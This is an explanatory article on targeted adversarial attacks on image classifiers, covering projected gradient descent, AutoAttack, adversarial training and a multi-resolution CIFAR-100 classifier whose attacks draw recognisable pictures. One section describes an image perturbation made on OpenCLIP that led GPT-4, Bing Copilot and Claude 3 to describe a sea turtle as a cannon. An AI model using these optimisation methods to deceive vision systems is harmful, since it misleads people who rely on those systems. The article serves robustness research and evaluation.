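# Adversarial attacks on CIFAR-100 classifiers that produce recognisable pictures of the target class

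## Targeted attacks on image classifiers, and why they usually look like noise

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list. An adversarial attack is a change to the picture, found by optimisation, that makes the classifier report a wrong class. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses that class, called the target class, in advance. Such attacks succeed against almost every ordinarily trained neural network, and the change usually looks to a person like faint static, even when the target class is something as familiar as "apple". A few classifiers behave differently. *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) reports that simple gradient attacks on the paper's own classifier produced recognisable pictures of the target class. This exception needs explaining because nothing in the arithmetic of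 an attack requires the picture to be recognisable.

### The dataset, the loss and its gradient

CIFAR-100 is a collection of small colour photographs that Alex Krizhevsky, Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton selected and labelled from a much larger set of tiny images. Krizhevsky's page *The CIFAR-10 dataset* lists its 100 classes, which include apples, mountain and snake. Each class has 500 training images and 100 test images. An image is 32 by 32 pixels, and each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so a classifier receives 3,072 numbers. A sister dataset, CIFAR-10, has the same format but only ten classes.

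From those 3,072 numbers, together called x, the network computes 100 raw scores, one per class. These are the logits, z₁ to z₁₀₀. The softmax function converts them into probabilities that are positive and add up to one:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The classifier reports the class with the largest probability. To measure how far it is from reporting a given class t, researchers use the cross-entropy loss:

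Lₜ = −ln pₜ = −zₜ + ln Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The loss is ln 100, about 4.6, when the classifier gives all 100 classes equal probability, and about 0.01 when it gives class t a probability of 99%. Training and targeted attacks both lower this loss. Training adjusts the network's weights, with t as the correct label. A targeted attack keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image's pixels, with t as the class the attacker has chosen.

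For that it needs the input gradient, the derivative of the loss with respect to each pixel value. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write it out for the correct class, and the same formula holds for a target class:

∇ₓLₜ = Σₖ (pₖ − 1[k = t]) ∇ₓzₖ

Here 1[k = t] equals 1 for the target class and 0 for every other class, and ∇ₓzₖ is a list of 3,072 numbers that show how logit k responds to each pixel value. The gradient is therefore a weighted sum of the logits' gradients. If the classifier assigns a photograph to class s with near certainty, pₛ is close to 1, all other probabilities are close to 0, and the sum reduces to approximately ∇ₓzₛ − ∇ₓzₜ. A step against this gradient lowers the score of the present class and raises that of the target. Once the target's probability reaches 99%, its weight in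 the sum has shrunk from about −1 to −0.01, and the gradient is nearly zero.

In a targeted attack, the gradient shrinks after the attack has succeeded, so this does little harm. It is a problem when the attacker only wants any wrong label, because a very confident classifier yields almost no gradient at the start. Croce and Hein show that the computer may round this gradient to exactly zero. This is a form of gradient masking, in which gradient attacks fail even though there are adversarial images close to the original.

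### Projected gradient descent

The standard way to use the input gradient is projected gradient descent, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the usual test of a classifier. For a targeted attack, one step reads

xᵢ₊₁ = P( xᵢ − α · sign(∇ₓLₜ(xᵢ)) )

and the whole procedure runs as follows.

1. Start from the original image, or from a random point within the permitted distance of it.
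2. Run the network forwards to get the loss for the target class, then backwards to get the input gradient.
3. Keep only the sign of each of the 3,072 entries, and move every pixel value by the same small amount α in the direction that lowers the loss.
4. Apply the projection P: bring any pixel value that has strayed too far from the original back to the limit, and any value outside the valid range from 0 to 1 back into it.
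5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.

The limit in step 4 is the L-infinity bound, which restricts how much any single pixel value may change but not how many values may change. The usual bound for CIFAR images is 8/255, or 8 of 255 brightness levels, about 3% of the full range. Mądry and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 network against attacks of 7 steps of 2 levels each and used 20 steps for their hardest test. The bound is a rough stand-in for a change that a person would hardly notice. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, remark that no distance of this kind measures human perception perfectly.

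*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains why changing each pixel value by 3% can be enough: the small effects add up. If a score is a weighted sum of n pixel values, and the weights have average size m, an attacker who moves every value by ε in the direction that raises the score will raise it by ε·m·n. With 3,072 values and a bound of 8/255, that is about 96m. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel, and typically shift the score by only about 1.7m if all the weights are equally large. Over short distances, a deep network behaves much like a weighted sum. Carlini and Wagner followed the target's logit along the straight line from an original image to its adversarial version, for 1,000 test images each of handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, and found it mostly linear, with a correlation above 0.9.

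The same account explains why the changes look like static. The direction in which a pixel value moves depends on the network's sensitivity to that one value, and nothing in the procedure makes neighbouring pixels move together, as they would have to in the outline of an apple. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression, which is a single weighted total, to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. For a model this simple, the worst possible change within a bound of 0.25 can be found exactly, and it is the pattern of the weights' signs. It raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%, yet a person looking at the pattern would not readily connect it with 3s or 7s. The optimum itself looks like noise in this model, so the noisy look is not the result of a poor search that missed a more picture-like solution.

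### A small change to a photograph, or a whole new image

Researchers use this method in two ways that are easy to confuse. One is the small attack, which starts from a photograph and stays within 8/255 of it. The attacked image still looks like the photograph, and the added pattern is visible only after subtracting the original and magnifying the difference. Changes this small can't turn a picture of a dog into a recognisable picture of an apple.

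The other use drops the bound. The optimiser can start from a photograph, a blank canvas or random noise, and change each pixel to any value between 0 and 1 until the target's probability is as high as desired. The changes can be large enough to form a picture, and the result is a complete image.

The share of small attacks that succeed is a measure of robustness. An attack with no limit on its size produces an image containing something that raises the target class's probability, but the image may be far from any photograph. It does not measure how many test images would change class under perturbations within 8/255. In principle, unbounded attacks on a classifier could produce clear pictures of apples even if small attacks also fool it.

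### Invisible changes and unrecognisable images

The first targeted attacks made only small changes to an image. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) looked for the smallest change, measured by Euclidean length, that would move an image into a chosen class while keeping its pixel values valid. They found one for every sample they tried on every network they studied. One of these networks was AlexNet, which was trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, with larger images than CIFAR-100. In one set of demonstrations, AlexNet labelled every altered photograph "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 images was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, less than two brightness levels.

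The direction of a change to an image mattered far more than its size. Random noise about sixteen times as strong as the adversarial change made handwritten digits barely readable, but the network still labelled about half of them correctly, compared with none of the adversarial digits. Many adversarial images also fooled networks with other designs or entirely different training images, so the effect was not specific to a single training run.

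A year later, in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) started from the average of all ImageNet images plus a little noise, rather than from a photograph, and followed the gradient until AlexNet gave the target class 99.99% confidence. The resulting images were mostly unrecognisable. A penalty on large pixel values made them somewhat more recognisable and slightly lowered the confidence. This was an early hint that the look of such images depends on the optimisation as well as the classifier.

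In the same paper, Nguyen and colleagues also evolved images by random mutation and selection, without gradients. Images built from regular patterns reached a median confidence of 88.11% across the 1,000 classes, while images mutated pixel by pixel reached only 21.59%. Some of the patterned images contained fragments of their class, such as red stitching on white for a baseball or a grid of buttons for a remote control. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that a network trained only to tell classes apart needs the features that separate them, not whole objects. The region of possible images that it assigns to a class may then be vastly larger than the region occupied by real photographs of that class.

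They proposed a generative model as a remedy, because it also learns which images are probable. Goodfellow and colleagues tested a model of that type on digits and still produced an error rate of 97.5% with a bound of 0.25. Their attack altered real digits rather than generating images from scratch, so the result weakens the case for the remedy but doesn't settle it.

Goodfellow and colleagues also showed that fooling a CIFAR classifier takes little searching. When they fed random noise to a CIFAR-10 network, it assigned 93.4% of the samples to some class with more than 50% probability. One gradient step from noise towards a chosen class reached that class 75.3% of the time on average, with rates of 100% for frogs and trucks and 24.7% for airplanes. They expected a lower success rate on datasets with more classes, because a step towards one class may accidentally raise the probability of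 another.

These networks are more than a decade old. *SPOOF* (Gupta, Adami and Dolson, 2025) repeated the experiment on three ImageNet classifiers: AlexNet, the later convolutional network ResNet-50, and ViT-B/16, a transformer from 2020. Its own method is a simple search that uses no gradients. The search starts with a black canvas, repeatedly picks a pixel and a colour channel at random, tries a random value there, and keeps it if the target's probability rises. ViT-B/16, the newest of the three designs, was the easiest to fool. After 50,000 trials per class, its median confidence was 99.61%, compared with 98.02% for ResNet-50 and 96.85% for AlexNet, with fewer than 4% of the pixels changed. The means for the two convolutional networks were lower, 75% and 80%, because the search worked less well on a minority of classes.

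When they repeated the older experiments, they gave pixel-by-pixel mutation about six times the original number of trials, and AlexNet's median confidence rose from 26% to 99.91%. The low figure from 2014 therefore reflected a short search and was not evidence of resistance.

Gupta and colleagues then retrained each classifier with an extra class for fooling images. With a longer search, their method again reached medians above 97% on all three, but pixel-by-pixel mutation fell from 80% to 3% on the retrained ResNet-50. They retrained only the last layer of each network, so the experiment provides little evidence about what deeper retraining could do. They tested no CIFAR-100 classifier, and none of the five measures they report involves human viewers. Still, ordinary classifiers that score highly on photographs can plainly be confident about near-empty images.

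### Training against attacks and measuring the result

The main defence is adversarial training, which trains a classifier on attacked images with their correct labels. Mądry and colleagues frame this as a minimisation with a maximisation inside it. For each training image, an inner search finds the change within the bound that raises the loss most, and an outer search adjusts the weights to lower the loss on that altered image. The inner search is projected gradient descent with the sign reversed, because it moves away from the correct label. On CIFAR-10, their network classified 95.2% of unaltered test images correctly after ordinary training and 87.3% after adversarial training. Under the 20-step attack, the adversarially trained version still classified 45.8% correctly.

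That last figure is a robust accuracy, the share of test images still classified correctly after an attack within a stated bound. A weak attack makes a classifier appear more robust than it is. Croce and Hein therefore assembled AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two are versions of projected gradient descent that adjust their own step size, a third looks for the smallest change that crosses into another class, and the fourth uses random search without gradients. They ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published classifiers. Nearly all had a lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported, and for 13 models the drop exceeded ten percentage points. They offer AutoAttack as a minimal test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack.

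CIFAR-100 remains hard by this measure. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compiles results for the 38 CIFAR-100 models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests models with AutoAttack at 8/255. On average, the models classify 66.61% of untouched images and 32.12% of attacked ones correctly. The most robust model reaches 75.13% and 44.78%, respectively. The leaderboard's newest entry dates from 2024, so these figures may miss later work.

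Classifiers also differ in how their training starts. Training from scratch starts from random weights and uses only the dataset at hand. Pretraining means training first on another, larger dataset, here ImageNet, before continuing on CIFAR. Fort and Lakshminarayanan built their main classifier on a network pretrained on ImageNet, so the features that shape its pictures may come partly from over a million photographs that are not in CIFAR-100.

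## The pictures drawn by a multi-resolution CIFAR-100 classifier

ResNet152 is a convolutional network with 152 layers. When it is pretrained on ImageNet and then finetuned (trained further) on CIFAR-100 in the usual way, small attacks almost always fool it, and optimising an image towards "apple" produces noise. Fort and Lakshminarayanan gave the same kind of network a different input and finetuned it in very small steps. Optimising an image towards "apple" then produced a picture of an apple. They released the work in August 2024 and presented it as a poster at a workshop of that year's NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference.

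### Four noisy copies of one image

The network receives four copies of each image, at 32 × 32 (the original CIFAR resolution), 16 × 16, 8 × 8 and 4 × 4 pixels. Each pixel in the smallest copy covers a block of 8 × 8 original pixels, so an apple becomes a few reddish squares. Each copy has red, green and blue channels, so the four together form a stack of 12 channels. ResNet152 takes images of 224 × 224 pixels, so Fort and Lakshminarayanan enlarge each channel to that size by smooth interpolation. The network processes the stack at once and returns one set of 100 logits.

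The copies also contain random changes. The image shifts by up to 3 pixels in each direction, the contrast and colour strength vary slightly, and every pixel value receives random noise. The paper gives the standard deviation of this noise as 0.1 of the full range in one place and 0.2 in another. These values are about three and six times the usual attack bound of 8/255, the largest change that a standard attack may make to a pixel value. The random changes continue during testing, so the same photograph can receive slightly different probabilities each time.

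Fort and Lakshminarayanan based the design on human vision. The eye constantly makes small movements, even when a person looks at one spot, so the brain receives many slightly different views of a scene. They used the shifts and the noise to imitate this, and they believe that both matter for a robust classifier. They picked the four resolutions arbitrarily and expect that better combinations exist.

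The smaller copies add 1,008 values to the original 3,072, but they contain no new information about the photograph because they are all computed from the original image and the random changes. An attacker still controls only the 3,072 pixel values of the CIFAR image. Backpropagation adds up the contributions of all four copies to the input gradient at each pixel, and the coarse copies push whole blocks of neighbouring pixels in the same direction.

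### Finetuning in small steps

The recipe for turning an ImageNet network into this classifier is short.

1. Take a ResNet152 with its ImageNet weights.
2. Replace the first layer, which accepts 3 channels, with a new one that accepts 12 and starts from random weights.
3. Replace the last layer, which has an output for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, with a new one that has 100 outputs and also starts from random weights.
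4. Train the whole network on the CIFAR-100 images and their labels at a small learning rate, the number that sets how far each training step moves the weights.

The paper gives two accounts of the last step. In one, the network trains for 20 epochs (passes through the training set) at a learning rate of 3.3 × 10⁻⁵. In the other, it trains for 10 epochs at that rate and then 3 more at a tenth of it. The basic recipe does not train on attacked images. The finished network correctly labels 65.70% of untouched test images, close to the average for CIFAR-100 models on the RobustBench leaderboard.

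Fort and Lakshminarayanan say that a small learning rate is key to the method. They finetuned networks for three epochs at a range of learning rates and attacked each one with the first two parts of AutoAttack. Networks trained at high rates could also reach good accuracy on unattacked images, but only low rates gave substantial resistance to the attacks. In a single run at 1.7 × 10⁻⁵, the resistance peaked early and then declined during training. Each measurement used only 128 attacked images, so the sampling error is about four percentage points and small differences between learning rates are unreliable.

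It is unclear why small steps help. Large steps may overwrite more of what the network learned from ImageNet. Fort and Lakshminarayanan only suggest a link to earlier work on how networks change during training. They published no pictures from the networks they trained at high learning rates. Such pictures could show whether the recognisable images disappear together with the resistance to attacks.

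The paper also describes a self-ensemble, which adds a prediction from each intermediate layer and combines all the predictions with a rule called CrossMax. This does not seem necessary to produce the pictures, since Fort and Lakshminarayanan attribute their main galleries to the multi-resolution ResNet152 and do not mention the self-ensemble there.

### Drawing on a grey canvas

The clearest demonstration starts without a photograph. All 3,072 pixel values begin at 128, the middle of the range from 0 to 255, which gives a uniform grey square. The optimiser then takes 400 steps of gradient descent on the loss for the target class t:

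xᵢ₊₁ = xᵢ − η ∇ₓLₜ(xᵢ), with η = 1

Unlike projected gradient descent, this procedure moves each pixel value in proportion to its own gradient entry, so values that hardly affect the loss hardly change. The steps also tend to get smaller because the gradient shrinks as the target's probability rises.

The changes to the image aren't limited to a small size either, and grey lies halfway between black and white, so the optimiser can use the full range of brightness and colour. The pattern it finds also has to work despite the random shifts and noise inside the classifier. A pattern that lowers the loss only at one exact position is of little use if the image moves by a pixel or two at the next step.

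A grey square has no edges, colours or textures for the optimiser to reuse, so everything in the finished picture must come from the network's weights, with some variation from the random changes. Starting from grey therefore shows what the network has learned more clearly than altering a photograph, which already contains much of the final structure.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan describe the results as easily recognisable. To show they had not picked only the best classes, they published four pictures for each of the 100 CIFAR-100 classes. All 400 start from the same grey, so the differences between the four pictures of a class presumably come from the noise and the shifts.

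Publishing every class rules out one kind of selection, but it doesn't measure whether people recognise the pictures. The gallery is organised by class, and anyone who already knows that a round red shape should be an apple will see one. A proper test would hide the labels and ask people to choose from the 100 classes, where guessing succeeds 1% of the time. It would also include real CIFAR-100 photographs for comparison, since people can't identify every photograph at 32 × 32 pixels. Fort and Lakshminarayanan ran no such test with independent raters and report no recognition rate.

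Such a test is harder for some classes than for others. CIFAR-100 has five kinds of tree (maple, oak, palm, pine and willow) and five kinds of people (baby, boy, girl, man and woman). A viewer could easily see that a picture with a trunk and a green crown shows a tree, but be unable to tell whether it is a maple or an oak. "Recognisable" could mean that a viewer can identify the exact class or only the general kind of thing, and for most classes the gallery does not show which is true.

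The pictures in the gallery also all come from ResNet152s pretrained on ImageNet. The paper includes a smaller network trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, but the gallery has no pictures from it.

### Turning one photograph into another

For attacks on photographs, Fort and Lakshminarayanan again took 400 steps at a learning rate of 1, and allowed each pixel value to change by up to 128/255, which is 16 times the usual bound and half of the full range. This limit is loose enough to allow a half-and-half blend of the photograph with any other picture, because blending changes no pixel value by more than half the range. But attacks on a brittle classifier under the same limit produce noise, so the size of the change alone does not explain the pictures.

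The main examples turn a pear into an apple, a cloud into a mountain, a camel into a rabbit and an elephant into a dinosaur. The changes use what is already in the photograph. A new edge divides the pear into two apples. The white of the cloud becomes snow, and a dark, sharp contour outlines the mountain beneath it. The elephant turns green and becomes spikier.

These images are striking, but some of the pairs make the task easier. A pear already has nearly the right shape and size for an apple, and an elephant has the bulk and legs of a large dinosaur. Random pairs of classes would be a harder test. Turning a pear into a mountain, for example, would show how much the optimiser can draw when the original photograph looks little like the target.

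In another example, Fort and Lakshminarayanan ran AutoAttack with a perturbation bound of 64/255 on a photograph of a bicycle. The classifier labelled the result "snake", and parts of the bicycle frame had become the snake's body. Because AutoAttack looks for any wrong label, the resemblance came from the attack rather than from a well-chosen target, but this is still one example that they selected for display.

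They also show six successful attacks on their most robust system, which combines three self-ensembles. One attack added something like the foot of a mushroom to a crab with a cap-shaped body, and the system's output went from 90% crab to 40% mushroom. Another added shading to a blurry stingray, and the output went from 90% ray to 30% shrew. A third gave a skyscraper a tree-like texture.

The final probabilities in the crab and ray examples are low, so these images are ambiguous even by the system's own output. The explanations also came after the new label was known. Someone who knows that the answer is "mushroom" can look for a stalk, and would probably find something else to point to if the answer had been "lamp". Descriptions from viewers who did not know the new label would be stronger evidence. The grey-start gallery is less affected by this problem because it shows whole objects rather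 than small alterations that need interpretation.

### The same procedure on two other classifiers

The pictures could result from the procedure itself, since 400 plain gradient steps from a grey square differ from a standard attack. Fort and Lakshminarayanan therefore repeated the procedure on two other CIFAR-100 classifiers. One was a brittle ResNet152 finetuned in the standard way. The other was a network by Wang and colleagues (2023), who had used adversarial training with images generated by a diffusion model. This network had been the most robust CIFAR-100 classifier on RobustBench, with a robust accuracy of 42.67%.

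The brittle network produced patterns that looked like noise. Fort and Lakshminarayanan describe the output of Wang and colleagues' network as "suggestive patterns, but not real images", and they considered only the multi-resolution network's pictures clearly recognisable.

They then showed the finished images to all three networks. The comparison covers two target classes, apple and girl.

| Network used to make the image | Target class | Multi-resolution network | Network of Wang and colleagues | Brittle ResNet152 |
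|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-resolution network | apple | apple | apple | apple |
| Network of Wang and colleagues | apple | another class | apple | another class |
| Brittle ResNet152 | apple | another class | another class | apple |
| Multi-resolution network | girl | girl | woman | girl |
| Network of Wang and colleagues | girl | another class | girl | another class |
| Brittle ResNet152 | girl | another class | another class | girl |

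All three classifiers label the multi-resolution network's apple image "apple". Two label its girl image "girl", and the third labels it "woman", a neighbouring class. For images from the other two networks, only the network that produced an image assigns it to the target class.

This agreement is evidence that the multi-resolution pictures contain more than the quirks of one network, because with 100 classes, another network would rarely label an image "apple" by chance. But Szegedy and colleagues found in 2013 that adversarial noise can also carry over from one network to another, so agreement between networks does not prove that an image resembles anything to a person. The brittle ResNet152's agreement is also weak evidence, because it has the same basic design and the same kind of pretraining as the multi-resolution network, and the two may share some quirks. The network of Wang and colleagues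 was trained differently, so its agreement on the apple is stronger evidence. These results cover only two of the 100 classes, though the same test would have been easy to run on all 400 pictures in the gallery.

The brittle ResNet152 is more useful as a control for the pictures. It also had ImageNet weights before finetuning but still produced noise, so pretraining alone does not make the pictures appear. The remaining possible causes are the four resolutions, the random changes and the small learning rate, and the comparison does not separate them. It also does not show whether the pictures would appear without pretraining.

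The comparison with Wang and colleagues' network is harder to interpret. It differs from the multi-resolution network in its input, its training images and its use of adversarial training, and any of these might explain the weaker pictures. The fixed settings may also have favoured one network, because a learning rate of 1 moves the image further on a network with larger gradients, and Fort and Lakshminarayanan report no separate tuning for each network. The result shows that a classifier can be fairly robust without producing clear pictures under these settings. A different step size, or a penalty on large pixel values like the one Nguyen and colleagues used, might have improved the pictures.

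### The Interpretability-Robustness Hypothesis

Fort and Lakshminarayanan take these results as support for what they call the Interpretability-Robustness Hypothesis, that "models producing more interpretable adversarial examples tend to be more robust". An adversarial example is interpretable if a person can see why the new label fits. Because the hypothesis is worded as a tendency across classifiers, a single exception would not refute it, though such an exception would make pictures a poor substitute for measuring robustness.

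Fort and Lakshminarayanan hypothesise that recognisable attacks are a sign of robustness. Elsewhere they describe these attacks as a side effect of robustness, which makes robustness the cause. The second claim could be true without the first, since robust classifiers might usually give recognisable pictures even if many classifiers that give such pictures were not robust.

The intuitive argument for the hypothesis depends on the assumption that the only way to raise a classifier's score for "apple" is to draw an apple. Drawing one takes large changes to many pixels, so an attacker who may change each value by only 8/255 should fail. But gradient descent finds one way of raising the score, and there may be others. A small, noise-like change could also produce the label "apple" while the gradient points somewhere else, in which case the same classifier would give good pictures and have little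 robustness.

The three-network comparison only partly supports the hypothesis. The brittle network fits it, because it has almost no robustness and produces noise, but the other two do not. Fort and Lakshminarayanan report a robust accuracy of 25.00% for the multi-resolution network on its own, well below the 42.67% of Wang and colleagues' network, yet the multi-resolution network drew the clearer pictures. Adding the self-ensemble raises its figure to 46.29%, but the pictures apparently came from the network without it. Three networks are also very few for a general claim, and *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* (2024), by Jie Zhang, Kristina Nikolić and colleagues, argues that the multi-resolution defence is not robust. The paper does not dispute that the classifier has perceptually aligned gradients, which means that following them adds features a person associates with the target class, but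 it argues that such gradients do not prove robustness.

If that criticism is right, the classifier that inspired the hypothesis is an exception to it. The pictures would still be a real property of the network and would need an explanation, but they could not substitute for an attack that tries to find the smallest successful change.

### Attempts to rebuild the classifier

ETH-DISCO, a distributed computing group at ETH Zürich, made a public replication, which Jabary (2025) describes in the master's thesis *Rethinking Adversarial Examples*. The group began before the original code was available and wrote its own versions of the network, the CrossMax rule and the training program. It then tried six learning rates, three training lengths and two CrossMax settings on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The best results came from a learning rate of 10⁻⁴ and 16 epochs, and longer training improved them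 by less than one percentage point.

When Fort and Lakshminarayanan shared their code, the group used it in place of its own version. The published settings were similar, with a learning rate of 3.3 × 10⁻⁵ and 6 epochs of training, although the paper gives two other figures for the training length. The code also included steps that the paper omits, such as randomly shuffling the order of the resolutions. The experiments that followed therefore tested the released code more than they independently reconstructed the method from the paper.

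Jabary compared all eight combinations of three training options: the random image changes, the shuffled resolutions, and a small amount of adversarial training. Shuffling alone reduced resistance to attacks, while all three together consistently worked best. The main experiments used either all three or none.

The attacks included a single gradient step, projected gradient descent, and overlays of coloured geometric shapes. Projected gradient descent on the final or intermediate layers could reduce accuracy to nearly zero without the three training options, but reduced it only slightly when they were used. Attacks on the self-ensemble's combined prediction were mostly ineffective, which could mean that the ensemble is robust or that it masks its gradients. Jabary concludes that the design is promising but can't reach the best available robustness without adversarial training.

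These results have limited bearing on the CIFAR-100 pictures. The main evaluation was limited to CIFAR-10 because the network needed graphics processors with at least 80 GB of memory, which were in short supply. Jabary warns that CIFAR-10 is easier and not representative. It is also uncertain which network the group used, since the thesis describes a ResNet-50 but the published model's name refers to ResNet152.

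Jabary's replication thesis did not try to reproduce the pictures. It mentions recognisable images only as a finding of the original paper and reports no attempt to generate them from a grey square. It therefore provides no evidence about whether the galleries can be reproduced. Generating the pictures would take little compute compared with the training, since each one needs only 400 gradient steps.

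The retraining in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* comes somewhat closer. Zhang and colleagues used the official code to train a CIFAR-100 classifier that labels 64.1% of untouched test images correctly, nearly the same as the original. Some of their attacks added recognisable features, including one that changed sea into apple, but others did not. This is independent evidence that attacks can produce recognisable changes in some cases, but it does not repeat the grey-start gallery because the attacks started from photographs.

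They could not attack the larger models from the paper, because Fort and Lakshminarayanan had not released them or their training code. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, objects that the public code is a quick demonstration and much weaker than a self-ensemble that uses all 54 layers of the ResNet152. That matters for comparisons of robustness, but it is less of an obstacle to checking the grey-start pictures, which apparently came from the multi-resolution network without the self-ensemble. Anyone who finetunes such a network can repeat the 400 steps for each class and show the results to people who do not know the targets.

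## Changing the optimisation instead of the classifier

Attacking the multi-resolution classifier with plain gradient steps on the pixels produces a picture of an apple, while attacking an ordinary ResNet152 the same way produces noise. Fort and Lakshminarayanan also attacked ordinary pretrained models without changing their weights, and instead altered how the attack searches for an image. This produced recognisable pictures too.

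### One change stored at many resolutions

A standard attack stores its change to the image as a single grid, with one number for each pixel and colour channel. A multi-resolution perturbation stores many grids of different sizes. For images of 224 × 224 pixels, Fort and Lakshminarayanan used every size from 1 × 1 to 224 × 224, enlarged each grid to full size by smooth interpolation, and added up the results:

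P = Σᵣ UᵣPᵣ, with r = 1, 2, …, 224

Here Pᵣ is the grid of r × r pixels and Uᵣ is the upscaling. The optimiser adjusts all 224 grids at every step. Together they hold about 11.3 million numbers, 75 times as many as the image itself, but the largest grid alone can represent every image that they can. The optimiser could leave the other 223 grids at zero and produce the usual static. The sum only affects which of the many high-scoring images the optimiser reaches first.

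Fort and Lakshminarayanan tried this on seven pretrained ImageNet classifiers at once, lowering the cross-entropy loss for a target class over 50 steps. The learning rate started at 0.005 and fell along a cosine curve. At each step they shifted the image by up to 5 pixels in each direction and added noise with a standard deviation of 0.6 of the full range, at least three times as strong as the noise inside the CIFAR-100 classifier. The results resembled their target classes. When they asked GPT-4 and Gemini Advanced what the pictures showed, the answers were correct in all eight cases. They could also split the target probability between two classes, and a mixture of "geyser" and "lakeside" produced a geyser behind trees on a lake shore.

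Using seven networks also helps, because a pattern that exploits a quirk of one network has little effect on the other six. These pictures therefore do not show how much the grids contribute.

### Four attacks on CLIP

A series of attacks on CLIP, a model that matches images with text, gives a better idea of what each ingredient adds. CLIP consists of two networks. One turns an image I into a vector v_I, the other turns a text T into a vector v_T of the same length, and the match between them is the cosine of the angle between the vectors:

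score(I, T) = v_I · v_T / (|v_I| |v_T|)

An attack raises this score for a chosen text, which replaces the target class. Fort and Lakshminarayanan used OpenCLIP, an open-source replication of the original model, and ran 300 steps with the same learning-rate schedule as before. They compared four versions of the attack using the text "a beautiful photo of the University of Cambridge, detailed".

1. A single grid of 224 × 224 pixels gave an image that looked like pure noise.
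2. With random pixel noise added at each step, a hint of structure appeared, but the image was still mostly noise.
3. With random shifts as well, the shapes of Cambridge buildings became visible.
4. With all resolutions from 1 × 1 to 224 × 224 as well, the result was a clear picture.

Each version keeps the techniques of the one before, so the series does not show what the grids would produce without noise and shifts. It also covers only one text, and Fort and Lakshminarayanan judged the images themselves. But the buildings already appear in the third version, where the attack still changes the pixels directly, so the noise and shifts clearly account for much of the result.

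The full method can also alter an existing picture. Starting from a painting of Isaac Newton, it changed mainly the face when the text named Albert Einstein, Queen Elizabeth or Nikola Tesla.

Some of these patterns also work on models that were not used in the optimisation. In one test, Fort and Lakshminarayanan altered a photograph of a sea turtle to match the text "a cannon", using only OpenCLIP. When each pixel value could change by up to 20/255, all four commercial models they tried still described a turtle. At 30/255, nearly four times the usual bound, GPT-4, Bing Copilot and Claude 3 described a cannon. Gemini Advanced first mentioned one at 70/255.

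### Why coarse patterns grow faster

Fort and Lakshminarayanan report the effect of the grids without deriving it. The calculation below, which is not from their paper, illustrates one mechanism.

Let g be the input gradient. By the chain rule, the gradient for grid Pᵣ is Uᵣᵀg, where Uᵣᵀ is the transpose of the upscaling. If upscaling simply copies each coarse value into a block of pixels (nearest-neighbour upscaling), the transpose adds up the pixel gradients within that block. A step of size η changes each grid by −ηUᵣᵀg. After upscaling and adding, the image changes by

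Δx = −η Σᵣ UᵣUᵣᵀg

An ordinary attack would change the image by −ηg. A row of four pixels, with grids of 1, 2 and 4 values, shows the difference. The one-value grid adds up all four gradients and moves every pixel by the total. The two-value grid does the same for each pair of neighbours, and the four-value grid treats each pixel separately.

| Pixel gradient g | From the 1-value grid | From the 2-value grid | From the 4-value grid | Sum |
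|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | (4, 4, 4, 4) | (2, 2, 2, 2) | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 7 × g |
| (1, 1, −1, −1) | (0, 0, 0, 0) | (2, 2, −2, −2) | (1, 1, −1, −1) | 3 × g |
| (1, −1, 1, −1) | (0, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 0) | (1, −1, 1, −1) | 1 × g |

The grids multiply a uniform gradient by 7 and an alternating one by 1, whereas a higher learning rate would speed up all three patterns equally. The grids also make neighbouring pixels move together, which an ordinary attack does not do. If only the first pixel has a gradient, (1, 0, 0, 0), the sum is (3, 2, 1, 1), so the pixel next to it moves two thirds as far as the first.

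The altered step still lowers the loss if it is small enough, because to first order the loss changes by −η Σᵣ |Uᵣᵀg|², which is negative whenever g is not zero. The alteration makes the optimiser settle the broad layout early.

In a full-sized image the preference is much stronger. For each colour channel, the single value in the 1 × 1 grid receives the sum of the gradients of all 50,176 pixels. By the same arithmetic, the 224 grids together multiply a uniform gradient by about 82,000, but amplify a pattern that alternates from pixel to pixel far less. Once changing the overall colour no longer improves the score, the uniform part of the gradient disappears and the next coarsest patterns grow fastest, so the image need not end up a single colour.

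Random shifts also suppress fine patterns. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of the four pixels with weights (1, −1, 1, −1), and the image shifts by one place at every other step, with the last pixel wrapping round to the front. The gradient then alternates between (1, −1, 1, −1) and (−1, 1, −1, 1), so it averages to zero. With equal weights, the gradient would be the same at every step and averaging would leave it unchanged.

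In a deep network, the gradient varies from image to image, and adding noise to the image averages it over many nearby images. Slopes that exist only at one exact combination of pixel values tend to cancel out. Noise would make no difference to a weighted sum of pixel values, because its gradient is the same for every image.

### The spectrum of the pictures

An image's spectrum describes how its variation divides between broad and fine patterns. A pattern's frequency f is the number of waves that fit across the image, and its power is the square of its strength. In natural photographs, power falls roughly as 1/f², so a pattern twice as fine has about a quarter of the power. White noise has the same power at every frequency.

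In their main text, Fort and Lakshminarayanan say the spectrum of their multi-resolution images is very similar to that of natural images, but their plot caption describes it as "very white-noise-like". The caption is probably a mistake, since it then contrasts these images with ordinary noise-like attacks. *Direct Ascent Synthesis* (Fort and Whitaker, 2025) reports a clearer result for a later version of the method, with a slope of about −2 on logarithmic axes, which matches the 1/f² spectrum of natural images.

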